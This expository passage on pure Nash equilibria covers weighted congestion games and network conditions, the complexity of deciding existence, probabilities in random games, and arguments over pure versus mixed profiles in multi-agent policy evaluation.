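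In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific and Weighted Congestion Games* (2006), Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that a weighted congestion game has a pure equilibrium if every player's strategies form a matroid and no resource's delay falls as its load grows. In a matroid, a player who can improve can do so by swapping a single resource for a faster one. The dictionary-order argument described earlier for single resources then works with a list of the resources' delays, ties broken by load, instead of the players' costs. After a swap, the resource the player left is no slower than before, and the one they joined is faster than the old one was before the swap. Each swap therefore moves the list earlier in dictionary order, so the swaps must end.

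Players reach an equilibrium if each best response consists of such improving swaps. Ackermann and colleagues report that best responses can cycle without this requirement. In the 2009 journal version, they also showed that the number of best responses before players reach an equilibrium can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the game.

They also proved a converse. If a collection of strategies is not a matroid, and no strategy in it contains another, then there is a two-player weighted game without a pure equilibrium in which each player's strategies have exactly this structure. To prove this, they find three resources *a*, *b* and *c* in the collection and set the other delays so that each player's only real choice is between *a* and the pair *b* and *c*. Overlapping the two players' resources then produces the three-resource example.

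The converse depends on being free to choose which resources the two players share. In a given application, the overlap may be fixed in a way that prevents the conflict, so strategies that don't form a matroid can still guarantee a pure equilibrium.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (Takazawa, 2024) extends the matroid result to games where the delay on a resource depends on which players use it, not only on their total weight. For example, two lorries on a narrow road may delay each other more than one lorry and several cars of the same total weight would. Every matroid game of this kind still has a pure equilibrium if an extra user never reduces the delay. The same guarantee holds if players care about the largest delay in their set instead of the sum, as they would if their traffic could move only as fast as its slowest link. It can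 fail if players care about a mixture of the sum and the maximum.

*Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) shows that rescaling removes constant weights from the problem if players can divide their traffic as finely as they like. The paper studies polymatroids, which extend matroids by letting a player put several units on one resource. For traffic that comes in whole packets, it leaves open whether equilibria of weighted games can be found quickly, even in classes of games where equilibria exist.

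### Choosing a single resource

In the simplest matroid games, each player chooses one resource. The guarantee explained earlier for these games covers M/M/1 queues when each user sends all their jobs to one server. Milchtaich (2009), in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, points out that minimising the waiting time 1/(*u* − *x*) is the same as choosing the server with the most spare capacity, *u* − *x*. M/M/1 delays can therefore prevent a pure equilibrium only if users need more than one server at a time.

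In the same paper, Milchtaich gave each player a personal fixed cost for each resource, such as the distance to it. If the rest of the cost is linear in the load, a pure equilibrium still exists. He also found a game with no pure equilibrium, which has eight players, five resources and a cost that rises more and more slowly with load.

Some resources become cheaper with more users, for example if the users split a fixed bill. Single-resource games are safe if all costs rise with load or all costs fall with it. Harks and Klimm showed that a mixture is also safe for two players, but not for three. In their example, players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 4, and each has two resources to choose from:

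| Player | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *g*: costs 5 alone, 1 with player 2 | *h*: costs 2 alone, 4 with player 3 |
| 2 | *f*: costs 0 alone, 3 with player 3 | *g*: costs 1 alone or with player 1 |
| 3 | *f*: costs 3 alone or with player 2 | *h*: costs 2 alone, 4 with player 1 |

Suppose player 1 chooses *h*. Player 3 then prefers *f*, so player 2 prefers *g*, and player 1 would rather be on *g* too. Now suppose player 1 chooses *g*. Player 3 then prefers *h*, so player 2 prefers *f*, which leaves player 1 alone on *g* at a cost of 5, and player 1 would rather be on *h*. Player 1 wants to switch in both cases, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

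The dictionary-order proof fails here because it assumes that a player who leaves a resource never harms those who stay. When a resource's cost falls with load, a departure raises the cost for everyone who stays. An equilibrium is still guaranteed if every player can use every resource, even when some costs rise with load and others fall. Harks and Klimm find one by starting with all players on the falling-cost resource that has the lowest cost when everyone uses it. They then let players move one at a time, lightest first, to resources with rising costs.

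### Restricting the network

The matroid result adds little for traffic, because on most networks a player's routes don't form a matroid. Milchtaich proved that they do only if they run through one group of parallel links, or through several such groups in series.

Requiring strategies to be routes doesn't by itself make more delay functions safe. Harks and Klimm showed that their conditions stay the same on networks with one-way links if all delays are positive. They proved the same for two-way links, except with exactly three players, a case they could not settle. In these proofs, players can have different origins and destinations.

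Milchtaich instead asked which network shapes guarantee a pure equilibrium for all weights and all delays that never fall with load. All players in his model travel between the same two points, but some links may be closed to some of them. He also assumes that a heavier player never has more permitted routes than a lighter one, and says he doesn't know whether this assumption is necessary.

Every weighted game on a network of parallel links has a pure equilibrium, however many links there are. The same is true of a few networks that can be made from three parallel links by moving the ends of one link. One of these is the Wheatstone network, which has two routes from *s* to *t*, one through *v* and one through *w*, and a link between *v* and *w*. Connecting networks with this property end to end preserves it, as does dividing a link into consecutive pieces. On every other network, some weighted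 game has no pure equilibrium.

The network of Goemans and colleagues, described earlier, is a Wheatstone network with a direct link from *s* to *t* added. Without that link, the game would have a pure equilibrium for any choice of weights, as long as delays never decrease as load increases.

Milchtaich's proof for the Wheatstone network converts it into three parallel links. Suppose traffic crosses the bridge from *v* to *w*. Every player leaves *s* towards either *v* or *w*, so charging for the road to *v* creates the same incentives as a suitable discount on the road to *w*. The same kind of replacement works for the two roads into *t*. After both replacements, each of the three routes has only one link with a cost. The discounts depend only on the weight of the other players, so these are no longer ordinary congestion games, but Milchtaich proved that they always have a pure equilibrium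 on three parallel links, though they may not on four.

Even when a network is sure to have a pure equilibrium, players may never reach one. Suppose two pairs of parallel links are connected in series, with delay √*x* on each link of the first pair and 0.35*x* on each link of the second. Players of weights 1 and 2 can use separate links in both pairs, which gives four pure equilibria. But they can also keep making profitable switches forever, with the lighter player switching so that they share a link only in the second pair and the heavier player switching so that they share one only in the first. The only networks that rule out such cycles are parallel links, with at most a single link before them and another after.

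Several versions of the problem are unsolved. More networks guarantee a pure equilibrium if every player may use every link, but Milchtaich left open exactly which ones. He also left open which networks guarantee one if the direction of each link is fixed in advance, and which do if players have equal weights but different delays on the same link.

### Deciding for a particular game

If a game belongs to none of these classes, one must examine the game itself to find out whether it has a pure equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* (Dunkel and Schulz, 2006) proves that deciding whether a weighted network game has one is strongly NP-complete, even if all players have the same origin and destination. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and "strongly" means that the problem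 stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small.

Their proof for a related case, in which players may split their traffic in whole units, turns a logical formula into a game that has a pure equilibrium exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Players 1 and 2 share a small network in which they cycle forever if left alone. A third player can stop the cycle by joining them, at a cost of at least 8, but can also take a detour that costs 7 plus any congestion on it. Each clause of the formula has its own player, who adds congestion to the detour only if the assignment satisfies that clause. The detour's cost reaches 8 only if every clause player does so. If even one clause fails, the third player prefers the detour and the other two go on cycling. One player in this game has weight 2, and all the others have weight 1.

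In the original setting, where each player uses a single route, the 2008 journal version shows that the problem is strongly NP-hard even for a fixed number of players. Milchtaich proved that it is NP-complete even with two players. He used the earlier game in which a delay of (10/9)*x*² leaves exactly one pure equilibrium. One player in that equilibrium is indifferent between two routes, so a tiny extra delay on one link would destroy it. Milchtaich inserted another network in front of that link, so that the players avoid the extra delay only if they can cross the new network without sharing any link. Deciding whether they can is itself NP-complete.

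The problem is also NP-complete for two players with equal weights but different delays on the same link. In that setting, *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* gives a fast method for networks of constant size.

The difficulty comes from games with a short description and a huge number of profiles. A network with a few dozen links can have millions of routes, and nobody would write out the payoff table. If the table is available, a computer can check each profile in turn. A meta-game between two players with 1,000 policies each has a million profiles, which takes very little time. Ten players with ten policies each, though, have ten billion profiles.

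## How often does a game with no special structure lack a pure equilibrium?

If we fill a two-player payoff table with independent random numbers and each player has two strategies, the chance that the game has no pure equilibrium is one in eight. The chance rises towards 37 percent as the number of strategies grows. It also depends heavily on how the players' payoffs are related. It is close to 100 percent in large zero-sum games, and zero if the players always receive the same payoff.

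Game theorists use "generic" in two ways. Johnston and colleagues call a game generic if no player is ever indifferent between two of their strategies, whatever the others play. The inspection game is generic in this sense, even though its payoffs follow a particular pattern. A property is called generic if almost every game has it, so that only a coincidence among the payoffs could remove it. For example, almost every finite game has an odd number of Nash equilibria, counting the mixed ones.

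Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, point out that neither having a pure equilibrium nor lacking one is a generic property. If we change every payoff in the inspection game by less than 1/2, each player's preferences stay the same, so the game still has no pure equilibrium. A pure equilibrium without ties also survives small changes. Games of both kinds are therefore common, and researchers draw games at random to find out how common.

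In the standard model, each player's payoff in each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so ties have probability zero. The choice of continuous distribution doesn't affect how often a pure equilibrium exists, because that depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes.

### Two strategies each

When two players have two strategies each, whether a pure equilibrium exists depends only on which strategy each player prefers against each of the other's two. Each of these four preferences can go either way, so there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns, all equally likely.

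In 12 of the patterns, at least one player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does. That player uses it, the other player has a single best response to it, and the result is the only pure equilibrium. In the other four patterns, each player's best strategy depends on what the other does:

- In two patterns, the players agree on which strategies should go together, as in the battle of the sexes. These games have two pure equilibria.
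- In two patterns, one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, as in the inspection game. Best responses cycle, clockwise in one pattern and anticlockwise in the other, and there is no pure equilibrium.

The chance of having no pure equilibrium is therefore 2/16, or 1/8. The average number of pure equilibria is (12 × 1 + 2 × 2)/16 = 1.

### More strategies

Suppose player 1 has *m* strategies, the rows of the table, and player 2 has *n*, the columns. A profile is a pure equilibrium if player 1's payoff is the highest in its column and player 2's is the highest in its row. These two events are independent and have probabilities 1/*m* and 1/*n*, so each profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/(*mn*). There are *mn* profiles, so the average number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 for a table of any size.

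Some games have several equilibria, so that average doesn't give the chance of having none. If we add up each profile's probability of being an equilibrium, we count a game with two equilibria twice. Inclusion-exclusion corrects for this by subtracting the probability that both profiles in a pair are equilibria, for every pair, then adding back the corresponding probability for every triple, and so on.

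Without ties, two pure equilibria can never share a row or a column. To choose *t* profiles that could all be equilibria, we choose *t* rows and *t* columns and pair them up, which we can do in C(*m*, *t*) × C(*n*, *t*) × *t*! ways, where C(*m*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* things from *m*. Whether each of these profiles is an equilibrium depends on a separate set of payoffs, so all *t* are equilibria with probability 1/(*mn*)^*t*. This gives

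P(at least one pure equilibrium) = the sum, over *t* = 1, 2, 3, …, of (−1)^(*t*+1) × C(*m*, *t*) × C(*n*, *t*) × *t*! / (*mn*)^*t*.

With two strategies per player, the sum is 1 − 1/8, which agrees with the count above. With three, it is 1 − 2/9 + 2/243 = 191/243, so about 21.4 percent of these games have no pure equilibrium. The share rises to 32.8 percent with ten strategies per player and 36.4 percent with a hundred.

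As *m* and *n* grow, the term for each *t* approaches 1/*t*! apart from its sign. The chance of no pure equilibrium therefore approaches

1 − 1 + 1/2! − 1/3! + 1/4! − … = 1/e ≈ 0.368.

Goldberg, Goldman and Newman found the formula and this limit in 1968. Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, proved that the limit is the same for any number of players, provided that at least two of them have a growing number of strategies. Dresher wanted to know how often decision-makers would need mixed strategies. More than a third of large random games have no pure equilibrium, and for two players with equally many strategies the share increases with the size of the game, so he was too optimistic in concluding that players with many strategies would rarely need mixed ones.

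### Why the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution

The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur when there are many opportunities, each event is unlikely, and the events are almost independent. Pure equilibria in a large random game fit this description. If two players each have 100 strategies, there are 10,000 profiles, and each is an equilibrium with probability 1/10,000.

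Powers (1990), in *Limiting Distributions of the Number of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*, proved that the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of strategies available to two or more players increases. Profiles are not fully independent. If two profiles differ only in one player's strategy, they can't both be equilibria, because that player prefers one of them. But each profile has few such neighbours (198 out of 10,000 in the example). Powers used a theorem by Chen to bound the error from this dependence, and the bound shrinks to zero as the game grows.

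In the limit, the probability of exactly *k* pure equilibria is 1/(e × *k*!), so about 37 percent of games have none, 37 percent have one, 18 percent have two and 8 percent have three or more. Stanford later found the exact distribution for games of any finite size.

The limit is different if only one player's list of strategies grows. Suppose player 1 has two strategies and player 2 has a very large number. Player 2 almost certainly has a different best response to each of player 1's strategies. Each strategy and the best response to it form an equilibrium if player 1 does no better by switching to the other strategy, which has probability 1/2. The chance that neither pair is an equilibrium is 1/4.

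Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon proved that the Poisson limit also holds when each player has a fixed number of strategies and the number of players grows, as did Rinott and Scarsini (2000) later in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*. With three players and two strategies each, the chance of no pure equilibrium is about 23 percent.

In these many-player games, near misses are much more common than equilibria. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games*, count the profiles in which every player uses a best response, except that one player may use their second-best strategy. With *N* players there are *N* + 1 of these on average, because the exception could be any of the *N* players. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1 and each player has two strategies, there is a 19 percent chance that the player in a near miss would gain less than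 0.1 by switching. Among a hundred near misses, at least one almost certainly has a gain this small. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that for any fixed ε above zero, the chance that some pure profile leaves no player more than ε to gain approaches 100 percent as the number of players grows. One can still construct arbitrarily large games without such a profile.

When a two-player game has no pure equilibrium, the players usually need to randomise over only a few strategies. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, cite a result by Bárány, Vempala and Vetta for games with payoffs drawn from a normal or uniform distribution. The probability that such a game has an equilibrium in which each player mixes only two strategies approaches 1 as the game grows.

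### When the players' payoffs are related

All these results assume that the players' payoffs in a profile are independent of each other. The table below gives the percentage of random two-player games without a pure equilibrium when payoffs are independent, when the game is symmetric, and when it is zero-sum. In a symmetric game, both players have the same available strategies, and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs.

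| Strategies per player | Independent payoffs | Symmetric game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 7.4% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 28.3% | 14.2% | 96.0% |
| 10 | 32.8% | 18.6% | 99.99% |
| Limit | 36.8% | 22.3% | 100% |

The zero-sum figures come from a formula that Goldman published in 1957. In a zero-sum game we only need player 1's payoffs. A profile is a pure equilibrium if this payoff is the highest in its column, so that player 1 doesn't want to switch, and the lowest in its row, so that player 2 doesn't. Of the 2*n* − 1 payoffs in that row and column, it must be the middle one, with the rest of the column below it and the rest of the row above it. The chance that at least one profile meets this condition is (*n*!)²/(2*n* − 1)!, which falls by a factor of about four with each extra strategy.

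If the players have identical payoffs, a profile is an equilibrium when its payoff is the highest of the same 2*n* − 1. This happens with probability 1/(2*n* − 1), so the average number of pure equilibria is *n*²/(2*n* − 1), roughly *n*/2. There is always at least one, because no player can gain by leaving the profile with the highest payoff in the table.

In a symmetric game, both players have the same best response to any given strategy. There is a pure equilibrium if some strategy is the best response to itself, or if two strategies are best responses to each other. A large random symmetric game has on average one strategy of the first type and 0.5 pairs of the second, and both numbers are approximately Poisson. Stanford (1996), in *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, proved that the chance of having neither approaches e^(−1.5), or about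 22 percent, as the number of strategies grows. With three strategies each, the only symmetric games without a pure equilibrium are those where best responses cycle through all three strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. This happens in 2 of the 27 possible patterns of best responses.

Most real conflicts lie somewhere between identical and opposed interests. To study this range, Rinott and Scarsini let the players' payoffs be correlated within each profile but kept them independent across profiles. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) summarise their result for normally distributed payoffs in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*. As the game grows, the number of pure equilibria goes to zero if the correlation is negative and increases without limit if it is positive. The number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 only if the correlation is exactly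 zero.

Mimun and colleagues give an exact formula for a similar model. In each profile of a two-player game, both players receive the same payoff with probability *p*, and independent payoffs otherwise. With *n* strategies each, the average number of pure equilibria is

*p* × *n*²/(2*n* − 1) + (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 1 percent, the average is 1.04 when each player has ten strategies and about 6 when each has a thousand. A slight common interest therefore makes little difference in a small game but makes a pure equilibrium almost certain in a large enough one.

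Payoffs can also be related through a network of which players affect each other. Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues studied random games on networks, in which each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and their neighbours'. They found that the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution as the number of strategies per player grows.

### Ties

Ties make pure equilibria more common, because an indifferent player has no reason to switch. Amiet and colleagues studied games with *N* players, two strategies each and independent payoffs that tie with probability α. In a given profile, a player's current strategy gives a higher payoff than the other with probability (1 − α)/2 and the same payoff with probability α, so the player has no reason to switch with probability (1 + α)/2. The profile is a pure equilibrium if this holds for all *N* players, which has probability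 ((1 + α)/2)^*N*. There are 2^*N* profiles, so the average number of pure equilibria is (1 + α)^*N*.

This number grows very quickly. *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) gives the example of 100 players who each win or lose with equal probability in every profile. Two payoffs then tie half the time, and the game has about 1.5¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁷, pure equilibria.

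Almost all of these equilibria depend on at least one player being indifferent between staying and switching. The average number of equilibria in which every player would strictly lose by switching is only (1 − α)^*N*, which is practically zero for 100 players. Adding a tiny independent random amount to every payoff would break the ties, so the game would again have one pure equilibrium on average, and the chance of having none would return to about 37 percent.

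With two players and the same win-or-lose payoffs, any profile where both win is an equilibrium. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues note that this makes a pure equilibrium very likely. If each player has *n* strategies, the chance that no such profile exists is (3/4)^(*n*²), which is less than 0.1 percent when *n* is five.

These examples have only two possible payoffs. Powers instead drew each player's payoffs from a list with as many values as the game has profiles. In small games, ties for the best response still raise the average number of equilibria, but they become rare as the game grows, and the number of equilibria again approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random n person games* shows that the mean of the limiting distribution depends on how fast the number of possible values grows relative to the size of the game.

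### How many cycles a large game has

If a game has no pure equilibrium, best responses must cycle. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) works out how many cycles a large two-player game has and how long they are.

A two-player game can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each strategy to the other player's best response to it. Every strategy has exactly one outgoing arrow, so players who take turns best responding follow a fixed path that ends in a cycle. A cycle of two arrows is a pure equilibrium, because each strategy is the best response to the other. The cycle in the inspection game has four arrows.

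Suppose each player has *n* strategies and all payoffs are independent. A cycle of 2ℓ arrows uses ℓ strategies of each player. There are [*n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − ℓ + 1)]²/ℓ possible cycles of this length, and each appears with probability 1/*n*^(2ℓ). If ℓ is small compared with *n*, the average number that appear is therefore about

(1/ℓ) × e^(−ℓ²/*n*).

The second factor is close to 1 for short cycles. A large game has on average one pure equilibrium, 0.5 cycles of four arrows, 0.33 cycles of six arrows, and so on. It has about a 39 percent chance of having at least one cycle of four arrows, compared with 63 percent for a pure equilibrium.

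Once ℓ is well above √*n*, the second factor is nearly zero. The average total is therefore roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/√*n*, which grows like half the natural logarithm of *n*. Multiplying the number of strategies by ten adds only about 1.15 cycles. The longest cycle is typically of order √*n*, so in a game with 10,000 strategies per player, it includes something like a hundred of each player's strategies.

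Relations between the payoffs affect longer cycles less than they affect pure equilibria. Large zero-sum games almost never have a pure equilibrium. Karelas and colleagues found that in these games, too, the average number of cycles grows like half the logarithm of *n* and the longest cycle is of order √*n*. In symmetric games, the average number of cycles grows like three quarters of the logarithm of *n*. Games with identical payoffs have no cycles longer than two arrows, because each switch raises the payoff that both players share.

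A large random game can easily have both a pure equilibrium and longer cycles, like the inspection game with settlement offers.

### Do random games resemble real ones?

Mimun and colleagues say it isn't clear what a natural probability distribution over games would be. Powers defends independent draws as a simple assumption for a game with no apparent structure, and as a suitable one if the players evaluate outcomes independently. That makes 37 percent a reasonable first guess at the chance that a large game has no pure equilibrium, if we know nothing else about the game.

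The 37 percent figure doesn't apply to congestion games in which all players have equal weights. These games have an exact potential and therefore always have a pure equilibrium, but drawing payoffs independently produces such a game with probability zero. Weighted congestion games can reproduce any finite game, but drawing weights and delays at random is different from drawing payoffs at random, so the figure doesn't carry over to them either.

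Meta-games also have structure, because each policy has the same strengths and weaknesses in all its matches. Suppose two players choose from the same *n* programs, and each player's payoff is the win rate of their program against the other's. If no two programs are evenly matched, the only possible pure equilibrium is for both players to choose a program that beats all the others. If an independent coin toss decided which program was better in each pairing, the chance that such a program existed would be *n*/2^(*n*−1). This is 75 percent for three programs and about 2 percent for ten.

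By contrast, when programs differ mainly in overall skill, if A beats B and B beats C, then A will probably beat C. At the extreme, where the more skilled program always has the advantage, the best program beats all the others, so there is a pure equilibrium however many programs there are. The game is still zero-sum, so being zero-sum isn't enough to make a pure equilibrium unlikely. The result for random zero-sum games also depends on the payoffs in different profiles being independent.

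If policies earn a shared reward for working together, games with identical payoffs are a more useful comparison. A fully shared reward guarantees a pure equilibrium, whether or not the entries in the payoff table are independent.

Sampling errors can be much closer to independent draws than the underlying payoffs are. Suppose ten programs are exactly equal in strength, and each pair plays 51 games. In the true game every profile is a pure equilibrium, because no choice of program gives an advantage. But in the table of results, chance gives one program in each pair more wins than the other. In about 98 percent of such tables, no program has a winning record against all nine others, so the measured game has no pure equilibrium. The lack of a pure equilibrium is evidence of a real cycle only if the win rates in the cycle differ from one half by more than chance would explain.

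## Why do some evaluators of policies prefer pure profiles to mixed ones?

A pure profile assigns each agent one policy, so an evaluator can run those policies together and measure the result. A mixed profile gives only probabilities over policies, and some researchers doubt that real players choose at random. In *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response*, Yan, Duan and colleagues (2020) say they prefer pure equilibria to mixed ones. Their model shows how the choice arises when several agents learn at once.

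### From a stochastic game to a meta-game

Yan and colleagues start with a stochastic game, in which agents act over many steps in a changing environment. At each step the environment is in one of finitely many states, such as the positions of several robots in a warehouse. Every agent sees the state and chooses an action. The state and the actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by β^*t*, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

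A stationary deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state. An agent with |A| actions in each of |X| states has |A|^|X| such policies, so with four actions and ten states it has 4¹⁰, or about a million. Each of these policies is one strategy in the meta-game. An agent's payoff in a profile is its expected discounted reward, averaged over the possible starting states.

In the simplest case there is only one state. Suppose the inspector and the taxpayer from the inspection game meet every year, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each has two stationary deterministic policies. The inspector can always audit or always trust, and the taxpayer can always cheat or always comply. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the meta-game is the inspection game with every payoff multiplied by ten.

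If all the other agents keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent can treat them as part of the environment and so faces a single-agent problem, which always has a deterministic solution. In each state, the agent can score each action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. Randomising between actions gives an average of these scores, which can't exceed the highest. Choosing the best action in every state produces a policy that is best from every starting state. The weights given to the starting states therefore affect the payoffs, but not which policies are best responses.

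Even if every agent has a deterministic best response to the others' policies, the game may have no pure equilibrium, because those policies may not be best responses themselves. In the inspection game, both players have a deterministic best response in every profile, but no pure equilibrium exists.

### The case for pure profiles

Goemans and colleagues consider randomising unrealistic in many games, especially those in which players normally make definite moves repeatedly. They give the example of auctions, where a bidder who sees the current price usually raises the bid or drops out rather than choosing a bid at random.

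They also constructed a game in which mixed equilibria misrepresent the outcome. Each of *n* agents can act responsibly, which guarantees a payoff of 1, or irresponsibly, by choosing one of several options. The combination of options chosen determines which one of the irresponsible agents wins a prize. An agent who knows what the others have chosen can always pick a winning option, so the best response to any pure profile is to act irresponsibly. Best responses lead to outcomes *n* times worse for the group than the best possible one. In a mixed equilibrium, agents can't tell which option will win, so most act responsibly and the group does almost as well as possible.

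The right analysis depends on what the players can see. The first applies to developers who retrain a program against rivals they have already studied, and the second to players who must choose simultaneously.

Greinecker and Podczeck (2013) note in *Purification and Independence* that applied game theorists have often preferred pure equilibria because players who maximise expected payoff have no incentive to randomise. Mixing is optimal only if all the strategies in the mixture are equally good, and then any one of them would do as well. At the equilibrium of the inspection game, auditing and trusting both give the inspector −1/2, so the inspector has no reason to audit exactly 40 percent of returns, as the equilibrium requires. But if the inspector audits 39 percent instead, the taxpayer does best to cheat every time, and the inspector's average payoff falls to −0.83.

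Pure profiles also take fewer measurements to check. To test whether a pure profile is an equilibrium, the evaluator has to measure the payoffs in that profile and in every profile that differs from it by one player's policy. With ten players and ten policies each, that is 91 of the ten billion profiles. With two players and ten policies each, checking a pure equilibrium requires measuring 19 of the 100 profiles, while checking one in which each player mixes three policies requires 51.

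Passing this check doesn't make a profile good. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) describes agents trained in environments based on the stag hunt, a game in which hunting together pays best but foraging alone is safer. The researchers grouped the trained policies into cooperative and defective ones and measured how each group did against the other. Agents trained in the ordinary way reached the equilibrium in which everyone forages, although they would all have earned more by hunting together.

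### What the α-Rank paper objects to

Yan and colleagues support their preference for pure equilibria in meta-games by citing *α-Rank* by Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), which proposes ranking policies by how they fare in an evolutionary process. Omidshafiei and colleagues object to evaluating policies by Nash equilibrium for three reasons: equilibria are hard to compute, a game may have many of them, and players who learn or evolve may never reach one. These objections apply to Nash equilibrium in general, and only some of them favour pure equilibria.

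One reason to prefer pure profiles is that mixed equilibria can be hard to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also solve every other problem in a large class whose solutions are certain to exist. Pure equilibria are easier to find if the payoff table is available, because a computer can find them all by checking each profile. This reason doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum meta-games, such as those built from Go or chess results, because computers can find a mixed equilibrium of those quickly.

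Pure equilibria lose this advantage in games with too many profiles to list, such as the large network games discussed earlier. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) shows that in such games it is just as hard to decide whether there is a pure profile in which no player chooses their worst response to the others.

Players in a game with several equilibria may all do badly if they select different ones, as when one person in the battle of the sexes goes to the opera and the other to the movies. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports a two-player game with 10,051 equilibria in which both players use the same strategy. Pure equilibria can be numerous too. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses an evaluation game with 80 of them. It also reports 128 approximate mixed equilibria, each of which gave the models a different set of ratings.

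Considering only pure equilibria leaves an evaluator with fewer candidates, and sometimes removes a poor one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the battle of the sexes also has a mixed equilibrium, with lower payoffs than the pure ones. With the payoffs used earlier, each person in the mixed equilibrium goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. They end up in the same place less than half the time and get an average payoff of 1.2 each, while either pure equilibrium gives each of them at least 2. An evaluator who rules out the mixed equilibrium still has to choose between the two pure ones, in which both people go to the opera or both go to the movies.

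**Convergence.** Omidshafiei and colleagues point out that all known learning and evolutionary dynamics cycle in some games. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) connects convergence to the computational result, arguing that if even a central computer can't find an equilibrium efficiently, simple learning rules can't in general reach one quickly. Players can also fail to reach a pure equilibrium, as they do in the inspection game with settlement offers if they start in the cycle.

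Pure equilibria do have an advantage if players start close to one. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) studied a family of learning rules known as "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned, and gives more probability to strategies with higher totals. A penalty keeps the player from committing to one strategy too quickly. They proved that an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby players only if it is strict, meaning that every player would lose by switching, and strict equilibria are always pure.

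The proof uses the fact that a strategy's payoff depends on what the other players do, not on how often its own player uses it. A region of possible starting totals therefore keeps the same volume over time, even if its shape changes. This means the region can't shrink towards an equilibrium in which players mix all their strategies. Further arguments rule out the other equilibria that aren't strict.

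This is a serious objection to mixed equilibria as predictions of where learning will lead. Omidshafiei and colleagues make the related remark that the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game isn't stable. But an evaluator who wants a recommendation rather than a prediction can compute an equilibrium and deploy it without waiting for the agents to learn it. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that the rule "go directly to a fixed Nash equilibrium" converges in every game.

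The α-Rank paper therefore only partly supports Yan and colleagues. The claim that randomising is itself unrealistic comes from Goemans and colleagues, whom they cite on auctions.

### The case for mixing

Programs can randomise easily, though people may find it hard. A team with several policies can draw one at random before each episode. DeepMind (2019) did something like this with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, whose training produced a "Nash distribution of agents" to play against professionals. However, an opponent who recognises the chosen policy during play can still adapt to it.

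Mixing protects a player from exploitation. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that a player always chooses rock will win every time, but nobody can gain an advantage over a player who chooses all three with equal probability. The same is true of the three Go programs compared earlier. Against an opponent who knows which program they will face, the value-network version of AlphaGo wins 40 percent of games, the policy-network version 30 percent and Zen none. A player who instead draws the value-network version with probability 5/8, the policy-network version with probability 1/8 and Zen with probability 1/4 wins half the games on average against any of the three.

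Mixtures help in training for the same reason. In a later post on AlphaStar, DeepMind (2019) explained that an agent that trains against its own latest version may cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without making progress. Training against a mixture of all earlier strategies is one remedy, although it wasn't enough to produce strong StarCraft players.

A player can also have a positive reason to randomise. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, accept that governments audit taxpayers at random, but argue that mixed equilibrium doesn't explain why they do. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know its audit rate, and it isn't indifferent between rates. Suppose the inspector can announce a rate and commit to it. If the rate is just above 2/5, the taxpayer complies and the inspector's average payoff is about −0.4. Committing to audit every return would give −1, and committing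 to audit none −2. The inspector therefore strictly prefers randomising to either pure strategy, and also does better than in the mixed equilibrium, where its payoff is −0.5.

Reny and Robson found another motive in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*. They suppose that each player's opponent may learn the player's mixed strategy before moving, and that only the player knows how likely this is. Almost every player then strictly prefers what they do, and in almost all games the result approximates the original mixed equilibrium. Some players actually randomise if best replies cycle among the strategies in use, as in the inspection game.

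### Mixed equilibria without randomising

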